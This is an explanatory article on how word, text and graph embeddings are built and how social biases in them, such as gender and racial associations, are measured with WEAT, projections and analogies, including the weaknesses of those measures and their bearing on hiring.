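# Social bias in word and graph embeddings, its effects in applications, and how it can be reduced

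## What are embeddings, and what does it mean for one to be biased?

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word, a text, a person or some other item. Software learns these vectors from data so that related items have similar vectors. Search engines, translation systems, résumé filters and friend recommenders all use embeddings, partly because arithmetic on vectors is fast and a vector carries more information than a name. Older language software gave each word an index in a dictionary, which didn't reflect the word's meaning. With embeddings, the vector for "nurse" can be close to the vector for "doctor" and far from the vector for "gravel".

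Since 2016, researchers have reported that word embeddings carry stereotypes about gender, race and other social categories, and since 2019 they have reported the same of embeddings of fact collections and social networks. They use "bias" to mean quite different things, and the differences are easier to see once you know how embeddings are made.

### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

The best-known method is word2vec, which a team at Google published in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013). It has two versions. One predicts a word from the words around it, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Both train on running text with no hand labelling. The team used about six billion words of Google News.

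Skip-gram starts by giving every word in the vocabulary two vectors of random numbers, in(w) for when the word stands in the middle and out(w) for when it appears as a neighbour. The program then moves through the text one position at a time. Where "nurse" is the middle word, it computes how probable each possible neighbour c is:

P(c | nurse) = exp(out(c) · in(nurse)) / Σ exp(out(x) · in(nurse))

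The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum runs over every word x in the vocabulary. The program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the words that appeared next to "nurse" more probable, then moves on. When training ends, the in-vectors are the embedding.

That sum takes a lot of computation, since a vocabulary can hold from a hundred thousand to ten million words. In a follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) replaced the sum with a shortcut they named negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbours, the program draws a few random words (two to five for a large body of text, up to twenty for a small one) and learns only to tell the real neighbour from the random ones.

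Training puts "nurse" near "doctor" because both words have to predict "patient", "hospital" and "ward", and similar vectors make similar predictions. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) concludes from the training rule that the vectors of words with similar contexts converge. If a body of text puts "she" near "nurse" more often than near "engineer", training favours vectors that reproduce this imbalance, just as it favours vectors that link nurses with hospitals.

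Directions in the space also carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Similarly, Madrid minus Spain plus France gives Paris. Such analogies are limited as evidence, because the search excludes the three input words and so can never return one of them, and because the pattern often fails. On a large set of these puzzles, with 640 numbers per word, Mikolov and colleagues got 55% of the questions about meaning right and 59% of those about grammar.

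### Cosine similarity

"Nearest" in these puzzles means having the highest cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). Suppose "nurse" is (3, 4), "doctor" is (4, 3) and "gravel" is (4, −3). Each has length 5. For nurse and doctor, the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For nurse and gravel, the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0. Doubling every entry of a vector would not change either cosine, because the cosine depends only on direction.

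Nearly every bias score for embeddings uses cosines, but *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that for some learned embeddings the cosines can be arbitrary even though the dot products are not. Skip-gram's predictions, for example, depend only on products between an in-vector and an out-vector. If we double the first entry of every in-vector and halve the first entry of every out-vector, those products, and therefore the predictions, stay the same. But in the toy example above, "nurse" changes from (3, 4) to (6, 4) and "gravel" from (4, −3) to (8, −3), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.58. In practice, the details of training select one of the many equivalent solutions, so real cosines are far from random, but bias scores computed from them are still somewhat arbitrary.

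### From single words to whole texts

Static word embeddings give each word one vector regardless of context, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverside or a lender. Word2vec, Stanford University's GloVe and fastText all produce static embeddings, though fastText builds each word's vector from those of its letter sequences. Contextual models, such as Google's language model BERT, compute a new vector each time a word occurs, based on the sentence around it. They distinguish the two meanings of "bank" better, but their bias is harder to study because a word like "nurse" no longer has a single vector to look up. Researchers have to choose sentences to put the word in, and their choice can affect the result.

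Search and matching need a single vector for a whole sentence or document, and contextual word vectors do not supply a good one by themselves. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) averaged BERT's output vectors and compared the resulting similarities with human ratings. The average correlation over seven test sets was 0.55, worse than the 0.61 they got by averaging older, static GloVe vectors. Training BERT further on pairs of sentences raised the correlation to 0.75. They also wanted one vector per sentence because it makes comparison much faster. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about five seconds with one vector per sentence, compared with 65 hours when BERT is run on every pair, which requires about 50 million computations.

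Software of this kind is called a text embedding model, and nearly all current ones share a design, according to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A language model produces a vector for each piece of the text, and a pooling step merges these into one. Contrastive training moves the vectors of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, closer to each other and moves those of unrelated texts apart. A recent example is Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *EmbeddingGemma 2*). It turns each token (a word or part of one) into 512 numbers, passes them through 24 layers that mix information across the whole text, and averages the results. It then converts the average to 768 numbers and scales the vector to length one, which makes the dot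 product of two such vectors equal to their cosine.

*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) divides current multilingual models into two families, those built on BERT-like encoders and those adapted from large language models. EmbeddingGemma 2, for example, starts from the language model Gemma 4. An embedding model that starts from a language model already has associations before its own training begins, and it may well keep some of them.

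### Vectors for facts and for people in a network

Embeddings can also represent data other than text, such as knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts stored as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, has profession, physicist). A knowledge graph embedding gives a vector to every entity and relation, and a score function turns the three vectors of a triple into one number. A higher score means the triple is more likely to be true according to the model (*Croppable Knowledge Graph Embedding*, 2024). TransE and ComplEx are well-known score functions. Training raises the scores of recorded triples and lowers those of triples missing from the collection.

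The usual application is link prediction, which fills in facts missing from the graph. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) gives the example (Frodo, is-from, ?) for a graph about *The Lord of the Rings*. The software scores and ranks candidates for the missing object, which is how *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) defines the task. This can cause harm when the query is about a real person. Given (a real woman, has profession, ?), the software guesses her profession from the other facts on record, which may include her gender.

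*DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) applies skip-gram to social networks, using random walks in place of sentences and members of the network in place of words. Each walk starts at one member and repeatedly steps to a randomly chosen neighbour until it reaches a fixed length, and the program generates several walks from every member. The walks resemble text in that a few members appear very often and most appear rarely, much as words do in Wikipedia. Training skip-gram on the walks produces a node embedding, a vector for each member, and members with similar neighbourhoods get similar vectors.

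Perozzi and colleagues wanted their method to work well in networks with homophily, the tendency of people to link to others like themselves. But where women mostly link to women, a walk that starts among women tends to stay there, so the vectors can separate women from men even though nobody supplied anyone's gender. Later methods such as Fairwalk change the rule for choosing the walk's next step.

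### How vectors enter a decision

A downstream task is an application that takes embeddings as input. One example is hiring, where both static vectors and text embedding models have been applied. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) trains word2vec on résumés from applications to eight American IT firms, picks out the words for skills, competencies and job titles, and averages their vectors into one vector per résumé. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) use text embedding models and treat hiring as a search problem. The query is the job description with a short instruction attached, and the documents are the résumés. The software computes the cosine between the query and each résumé, and the most similar résumés go to a human recruiter.

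Suppose three candidates score 0.71, 0.70 and 0.66 against a job description, and the employer interviews the top two. The third misses out by 0.04. This margin is realistic, since Wilson and Caliskan found that résumés from the right occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than résumés from a different one. An irrelevant detail, such as a first name, could reorder a shortlist if it shifted scores by a similar amount.

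### Three things that go by the name of bias

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language software, 54 of them on embeddings, and found that researchers used the word to mean quite different things. Even by "racial bias", some papers meant that African American names lie closer to unpleasant words in a vector space. Others meant that a system assigns different emotional intensity to sentences containing those names, or that a filter rates tweets in African American English as more offensive.

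It helps to distinguish three claims about bias. The first is that the vectors contain an association, such as female words lying nearer to family words and male words nearer to career words. An intrinsic measure quantifies this association from the vectors alone, and the most common is WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test. The second claim is that an application treats groups differently, which an extrinsic measure captures, usually as a gap in error rates. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hiring system that wrongly rejects more qualified women than qualified men. The third claim is that somebody suffers harm.

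None of these guarantees the others. A warehouse could search its parts catalogue using vectors that associate "she" with "nurse" without harming anyone. An employer could start with vectors that have no measurable gender association, train a classifier on its own past hiring decisions, and still end up rejecting women. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), researchers have come to treat bias as a family of context-dependent measurements, partly because intrinsic scores can change while an application's behaviour does not.

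Harm takes two forms. Allocative harm (many papers write "allocational") arises when a system distributes jobs, loans, visibility in search results or other resources and opportunities unfairly among groups. Representational harm arises when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or fails to recognise that it exists. A stereotype can lead to a lost job, but *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) stresses that representational harm can do damage even when it does not affect how anything is allocated. Of the papers that Blodgett and colleagues read, 30 gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite unfair résumé filtering as a reason to study stereotypes, without measuring any filtering.

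### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

To decide whether an application treats groups differently, one needs a definition of treating them the same. Two are in wide use. Write D = 1 for a positive decision (a place on the shortlist, a loan, a recommendation), G for a person's group and Q = 1 for a person who is in fact qualified. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions:

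Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B)

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires equal rates among the qualified:

Pr(D = 1 | G = A, Q = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B, Q = 1)

The following counts are invented. Each group has 100 applicants, of whom 40 are qualified, and the software shortlists 30 from each.

| | Group A | Group B |
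|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 40 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 28 | 12 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 2 | 18 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 30% | 30% |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 70% | 30% |

Demographic parity holds exactly, but equal opportunity fails badly because a qualified person has a 70% chance of being shortlisted in group A and a 30% chance in group B. Selection within group B is no better than random, since 30% of its unqualified applicants were shortlisted too. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without ill intent, when developers have little or no training data on one group and the software cannot distinguish its good candidates from its bad ones.

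They also object that demographic parity can rule out a system that makes no mistakes. If 60% of applicants in one group and 30% in the other were qualified, a system that shortlisted exactly the qualified people would violate demographic parity but satisfy equal opportunity, since it would shortlist 100% of the qualified applicants in both groups. Whether that counts against demographic parity depends on how far one trusts the "qualified" labels. The data from the eight IT firms record whether each applicant got a callback. If an auditor treats callbacks as the sign of being qualified, equal opportunity means agreeing with past recruiters' callbacks equally often in both groups, however prejudiced those recruiters were.

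Hiding the sensitive attribute from the software does not guarantee either condition. Hardt and colleagues call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other features usually reveal the attribute. Embeddings are an extreme case, since none of the 768 numbers in a résumé's vector is labelled "gender", yet together they may reveal it. The two conditions also do not identify the cause of unfairness. Both depend only on counts of groups, qualifications and decisions, and Hardt and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can distinguish between certain situations that differ in how the unfairness arises. A table like the one above would look the same whether the fault lay in the résumés, the vectors or the rule that turns scores into a shortlist.

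## Do word embeddings encode social stereotypes, and how well can this be measured?

Word embeddings do encode social stereotypes. Between 2016 and 2018, three research teams, each using its own measure, found that static word embeddings place some occupations nearer to words for women and others nearer to words for men, in an order that roughly matches both popular stereotypes and labour statistics. Measuring how much bias a given embedding contains is harder, because the usual scores depend on which words a researcher picks and on how the vectors are spread out in space.

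### A gender direction in Google News

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a word2vec embedding that was trained on Google News and represents each word as 300 numbers. Professional journalists wrote much of that text, which might be expected to limit its bias. The team subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and measured how far each occupation word lies along the resulting direction.

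Four invented vectors illustrate the calculation: man = (1, 0, 0), woman = (0, 1, 0), engineer = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) and nurse = (0.4, 0.6, −0.5). Woman minus man is (−1, 1, 0). Dividing this by its length, √2, gives a direction of length one, and a word's projection is the dot product of its vector with that direction. The projection of engineer is −0.141, on the male side, and that of nurse is +0.141, on the female side. The third entry, where engineer and nurse differ most, has no effect on either projection.

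In the word2vec embedding trained on news, the occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain. Ten American crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their ratings had a moderate rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' projections onto the she-he axis, so the two measures differed for many occupations. Projections of the same words in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the word2vec projections, so the pattern is not specific to one algorithm or to news writing.

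A direction computed from a single pair of words is unreliable, partly because words such as "man", which is also an exclamation and a verb, have several uses. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore computed the difference between the word vectors in each of ten pairs, such as she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John. The ten differences were not parallel, but principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, showed that one direction accounted for most of their variation. This does not happen with random vectors. The team called this direction the gender direction. To reduce bias, they removed it from words that should be neutral.

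They also asked crowd workers to list words that are gendered by definition (such as "waitress") or by stereotype (such as "sewing" and "football"). From each list they kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender, and they labelled a word female if its vector was closer to "she" than to "he". The labels matched the crowd's for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. This is better evidence than the occupation ratings because the crowd came up with the words without reference to the vectors. However, people asked for stereotypes tend to name the clearest cases.

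To put one number on a whole embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged the size of the cosine between each neutral word w and the gender direction g:

DirectBias = mean over all neutral words w of |cos(w, g)|

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" reports an average absolute cosine of 0.08 between 327 occupation words and the gender direction. The paper treats this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. But two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so the typical occupation has only a modest gender component, even if the extremes are striking.

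Gender can also affect how neutral words relate to one another. On a direction running from "football" to "softball", "receptionist" and "waitress" lie towards the softball end. Gender's contribution to such a link can be estimated by removing the gender component from both word vectors, rescaling them to length one and computing their similarity again. This removed 67% of the original similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". For "pitcher" and "softball" the reduction was −1%, close to zero as it should be, since pitchers play softball. Deleting every explicitly gendered word from the vocabulary would not remove links like the one between "receptionist" and "softball", because neither word is explicitly gendered.

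### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapts the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological test from 1998, to word embeddings. In the IAT, people pair words with categories as fast as they can. Most are quicker when flowers go with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely two concepts are linked in the mind. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors.

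A WEAT needs four lists. X and Y are two equally long lists of target words, such as male names and female names. A and B are two lists of attribute words, such as career words and family words. The association of a single target word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

With the four example vectors, let A contain only "man" and B only "woman". The length of engineer is √0.77, or 0.877, so its cosine with man is 0.6/0.877 = 0.684 and its cosine with woman is 0.4/0.877 = 0.456. The association is +0.228. For nurse the two cosines change places and the association is −0.228. The test statistic adds up the associations in each target list and takes the difference:

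S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) over X − Σ s(y, A, B) over Y

If X contains only engineer and Y only nurse, S is 0.456. The effect size, d, expresses the gap between the two lists in standard deviations:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y

The effect size can be at most 2. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

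A permutation test then estimates whether luck could explain the result. The researcher pools the words of X and Y, divides them into two equal lists in every possible way and computes S for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a larger S than the real one:

p = Pr[S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)]

Two lists of eight words allow 12,870 divisions. For longer lists the number becomes astronomical, and researchers draw a random sample.

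Caliskan and colleagues used a GloVe embedding built from 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from the psychological studies, which kept them from choosing words to fit the answer they expected. The table compares their effect sizes with those the studies found in people.

| Targets | Attributes | d, people (IAT) | d, GloVe (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
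| Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths / arts words | Male / female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science / arts words | Male / female | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

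Every association tested came out in the same direction as in people, with p-values of 0.018 or less. Two further tests used names from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés identical except for the name. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the embedding, those names were also closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. This fits the idea that associations in language contribute to discrimination, but the embedding test did not measure employers' decisions.

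The table's scores for GloVe and for people can't be compared directly, because the standard deviation in an IAT describes differences between people, while in a WEAT it describes differences between words. GloVe's higher score on careers (1.81 against 0.72) therefore doesn't show that it is more sexist than people. The first draft of their paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), compares a WEAT to measuring the average association of everyone who wrote the text, with no way to see how much those writers differ. A WEAT also doesn't isolate the implicit attitudes that give the IAT its name, since people also write down prejudices they hold openly. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT scores mix the two.

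Caliskan and colleagues also found that, across 50 occupations, an occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its US workers who were women in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Tracy, the association correlated at 0.84 with the share of people with that name who were women in the 1990 census. The draft reports that all these tests were repeated on the word2vec news embedding, and every effect was again large and statistically significant. The vectors therefore contain accurate information about the labour market as well as attitudes, and the "stereotypes" about occupations may be no more than employment statistics.

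### A century of text compared with the census

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues provide the best data on that question in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018). They averaged the vectors of words for women (such as "she" and "female") into one vector, did the same for men, and measured the straight-line distance from each average to each occupation word. An occupation's bias score is the difference between its two distances. In the Google News embedding, the relative share of women in an occupation in 2015 accounted for about half of the variation in the scores (r² = 0.499). Occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women had scores near zero.

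They then turned to nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on books and other American texts. The scores correlated with the census figures in every decade, though more weakly, with r² as low as 0.123. Occupations that employed as many women as men still lay closer to the words for men. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, as more women entered the listed occupations, the average score moved steadily towards zero. A given score corresponded to roughly the same percentage of women in every decade.

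The results for ethnicity are less consistent. Garg and colleagues represented each group by 20 common surnames. Census occupation data explained 28% of the variation in occupation scores for Hispanic names but only 6.5% for Asian names. Yet professor, scientist and physicist were among the ten occupations closest to Asian names, consistent with the "model minority" stereotype. They could not analyze Black Americans because their surnames overlap too much with those of White Americans.

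In an earlier version of *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) compared how well stereotypes and employment predicted an embedding's gender scores for occupations. They measured stereotypes with crowd ratings collected by Bolukbasi's team, and employment by the share of workers in each occupation who were women. Separately, the crowd ratings explained 66% of the variation in the embedding's scores and employment explained 41%. When both were included in one regression, the crowd ratings remained a strong predictor (p < 10⁻⁵), but employment added nothing detectable (p > 0.2). When an occupation's vector was more "female" than its workforce would suggest, its crowd rating tended to err in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two errors.

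If the vectors merely described the job market, the crowd workers' opinions should not have predicted them better than the census did. This is good evidence against that objection, but it is not conclusive, because American crowd workers in the 2010s may not represent the country and the regression covers only occupations with both crowd opinions and census data.

The scores are much noisier for adjectives. Garg and colleagues compared them with surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people had rated 230 adjectives as typical of men or women. The correlations were statistically significant, but r² was as low as 0.095. Scores for single words can be unreliable. In the historical embeddings, "hysterical" fell from the five adjectives closest to women in 1920 to outside the top hundred in 1990, while "emotional" moved closer to women. Yet in the Google News embedding, "hysterical" is closer to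 women than "emotional" is. For this reason, the researchers warn against focusing on individual words and rely on averages over long lists.

### Where the associations come from

The algorithms contain no rule about gender or race, so the associations have to come from the text. Skip-gram, as the previous section explained, pulls together the vectors of words that have similar neighbours. GloVe works from counts, which makes the link easier to see. The software first goes through the text and records X(i, j), a weighted count of how often word j appears near word i. It then looks for vectors w and u, and for two adjustment terms b and c, such that

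w(i) · u(j) + b(i) + c(j) ≈ log X(i, j)

for as many pairs of words as possible, with more weight on frequent pairs. If writers mention "she" near "nurse" twice as often, the target for that pair rises by log 2, or about 0.69, and training moves the vectors to fit.

Embeddings reflect more than direct co-occurrence. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Counting only such phrases would therefore link nurses with men. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to female words, because training also uses the other contexts that nurses and women share. This is one reason embeddings reveal associations that simple counts miss. Caliskan and colleagues cite pilot experiments in which raw co-occurrence counts gave much weaker results.

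Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, traced WEAT scores back to particular documents. The direct method is to delete one document, retrain the embedding and see how much the score changes, but repeating this for every article in a newspaper archive is impractical. They instead start from the count table for the whole collection, which is the sum of the tables for the individual documents. Subtracting one document's table shows which counts would change without it. They then estimate how the vectors of the affected words would shift, holding the rest of the trained model fixed, and compute the WEAT score with the shifted vectors. Only words that are in both the document and the WEAT lists need new vectors, which makes it feasible to go through an entire collection.

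Brunet and colleagues estimated how removing text from a corpus would change the WEAT score of the resulting embedding. The estimates were very accurate on both Simple English Wikipedia and two decades of *New York Times* articles. The method can therefore identify the documents whose removal would lower the measured bias most. It also provides causal evidence that the bias comes from the text, since changing the text changes the score by the predicted amount. But the method relies on the WEAT score, so any flaw in that score also affects which documents it identifies.

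### What the famous analogies can show

The best-known but weakest evidence of bias is the puzzle that gave Bolukbasi's paper its title, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x", for which the embedding gave "homemaker". As in the king and queen puzzle, the search leaves out the words in the question because, as Bolukbasi and colleagues note in an appendix, the nearest word is very often the one the puzzle started from.

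With the four example vectors, the target for "man is to engineer as woman is to x" is engineer − man + woman = (−0.4, 1.4, 0.5). Its cosine is 0.91 with woman, 0.42 with engineer, 0.32 with nurse and −0.26 with man. Without the rule that excludes the query words, the answer would be "woman", and the best occupation would be "engineer". With the rule, the software has to return "nurse", the only word left. A real vocabulary has thousands of other candidates, but the rule still rules out "man is to programmer as woman is to programmer", however unbiased the vectors are. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot made this point in *Fair Is Better than Sensational: Man Is to Doctor as Woman Is to Doctor* (2020).

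Bolukbasi's team did most of their analogy work with a different procedure, which takes only "she" and "he" and searches for pairs of words x and y that differ in the same way. It scores each pair by

cos(she − he, x − y), provided that x and y are no more than a distance of 1 apart

All their vectors have length one, so this limit keeps only pairs that are fairly similar in meaning. But the procedure always contrasts two different words, because if x and y were the same word, x − y would be zero and have no direction.

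Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 best-scoring pairs. At least half of them called 29 of the pairs stereotyped, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and 72 appropriate, such as queen–king. A workshop paper by the same team, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), reports results for 1,000 pairs, in which 21% of the judgements were "stereotyped" and 32% were "nonsensical". These figures are more informative than any single example because they include the failures. They show that many of the contrasts the vectors produce are sexist, but not that the vectors rank sexist answers above neutral ones, because the procedure did not allow neutral answers.

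None of this affects the occupation projections or WEAT, which involve no search and no excluded words. They have other problems.

### What a WEAT score depends on

A WEAT score compares two groups of words by how much closer each is to one set of attribute words than to another. In the test of young and old people's names, a positive score means that the young names have the stronger association with pleasant words relative to unpleasant ones. The old names may still be closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. If the average association with pleasantness were +0.10 for the young names and +0.04 for the old ones, both groups would be closer to pleasant words, and the effect size could still be large. The two averages must be checked separately because they can't be recovered from the effect size.

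The effect size also doesn't measure how large the associations are. In the example with engineer and nurse, the mean difference is 0.456 and the standard deviation is 0.228, so d = 2, the maximum. If the two associations were +0.001 and −0.001, d would still be 2, because the standard deviation would shrink along with the difference. With one word in each list, d is at its maximum whenever the two words' associations differ at all. Longer lists make this less extreme, but d still measures how cleanly the two lists separate, so very slight associations will produce a high score if they are consistent within each list.

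The p-value is supposed to guard against reading too much into the result, and *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes that a large effect size in this test does not guarantee strong significance. With two words in each list, there are only six ways to divide them, so even a perfect separation would arise by chance one time in six. But the permutation test only accounts for chance in how the chosen words fall into two lists, not for whether other names or career words would have given a different result.

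Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst analysed these weaknesses formally in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) and showed that the outcome depends on which attribute words are chosen and how often they appear in the training text. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), they also proved that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. They proposed replacing it with the dot product between a word's vector and a direction, such as man minus woman, scaled to length one. This gives +0.141 for engineer and −0.141 for nurse, the same sizes as the projections above. Unlike d, this number shrinks as the association weakens.

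Word frequency is a particular worry for the tests of racial bias. Caliskan and colleagues dropped several African American names because they were too rare in the web text, and deleted an equal number of European American names at random to keep the lists the same length. If the remaining African American names were also rarer than the European American ones, some of the measured difference could reflect how rare the names were rather than racial attitudes.

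Changing the words used in a bias test can show whether the results depend on them. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) replaced the short attribute lists with much larger ones from a standard psychological dictionary and again found European American names closer to positive words than African American names. It found no clear difference of this kind between men's and women's names, so the method does not find bias in every comparison. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) used an algorithm to generate the tests from a list of first names, so no human chose which stereotypes to look for. Crowd workers confirmed that the associations the algorithm found in three public embeddings were largely consistent with human stereotypes.

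Researchers have also run the gender tests in many languages besides English. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (2023) translated the career–family, maths–arts and science–arts word lists and applied WEAT to fastText embeddings trained on Wikipedia in 82 languages and web text in 75. Its main finding is that the stereotypes are stronger in richer and more individualistic countries. That conclusion depends on comparing the size of WEAT scores across embeddings. This is riskier than using WEAT to test whether an association exists, for the reasons above and one more.

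### Correcting for crowded vectors

Cosines are easiest to interpret when vectors point in all directions about equally. In many embeddings they crowd into one part of the space, a condition called anisotropy, and then even unrelated words have a high cosine. If we add 3 to the last entry of all four example vectors, man becomes (1, 0, 3), nurse becomes (0.4, 0.6, 2.5), and the cosine between man and woman rises from 0 to 0.9. The association of engineer falls from +0.228 to +0.018, and that of nurse from −0.228 to −0.024. The words still differ by the same amount along the man–woman direction, but most of the cosine now comes from the part they all share. The two associations also shrink by different amounts, and this unevenness can raise or lower an effect size.

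Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, correct for this with a method called whitening. From a large sample of vectors they compute the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. They then replace each vector x by

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Whitening subtracts μ, which removes the part the vectors share, and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), which makes them vary equally in every direction. The ten tests of Caliskan and colleagues were run on seven models before and after whitening. Whitening changed the statistical significance of 22 of the 70 results, with 12 losing significance and 10 gaining it.

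The problem is worst in contextual models. Two random vectors from the language model GPT-2 had an average cosine of 0.997, and before correction, musical instruments scored as less pleasant than weapons (d = −0.87). After correction, the expected association appeared (d = 1.05). Vectors in static embeddings are much less similar to one another, with average cosines of 0.192 for GloVe and 0.059 for word2vec, but correction changed some of their results too. The table gives effect sizes before and after whitening, and "n.s." marks results that are not significant at the 5% level.

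| Test | GloVe before | GloVe after | word2vec before | word2vec after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| Instruments / weapons, pleasantness | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.63 | 1.03 |
| Racial names from the IAT, pleasantness | 0.95 | 0.24 (n.s.) | 0.67 | 0.22 (n.s.) |
| Racial names from the résumé study, pleasantness | 1.32 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 0.78 |
| Male / female names, career or family | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.89 | 1.81 |
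| Maths / arts, gender | 1.28 | 1.27 | 0.97 | 0.09 (n.s.) |
| Science / arts, gender | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 0.59 (n.s.) |
| Mental / physical disease, permanence | 1.30 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Young / old names, pleasantness | 0.75 (n.s.) | 0.39 (n.s.) | 0.72 (n.s.) | 0.33 (n.s.) |

Even before whitening, the GloVe figures differ from those of Caliskan and colleagues because Ono and colleagues used a smaller version of GloVe, with 100 numbers per word. The age result was already missing in that version before whitening, so it seems to depend on which embedding is used.

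Whether the corrected scores are more accurate depends on the model. For GloVe, whitening brought the cosines closer to human judgements of similarity on all three benchmarks that Ono and colleagues tried, which is a good reason to prefer the corrected scores. For word2vec, it made the match slightly worse on two of the three. The word2vec vectors were hardly crowded before whitening, so the fact that the maths and science results disappeared is weaker evidence against those results than it seems. The correction also depends on the sample of text used to estimate μ and Σ, and Ono and colleagues recommend reporting scores with and without it.

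The most secure gender result is the association of male names with careers and female names with family. It appeared in Caliskan's large GloVe model and in both static models here, and whitening barely changed it. The link between maths and men holds in GloVe but is doubtful in word2vec.

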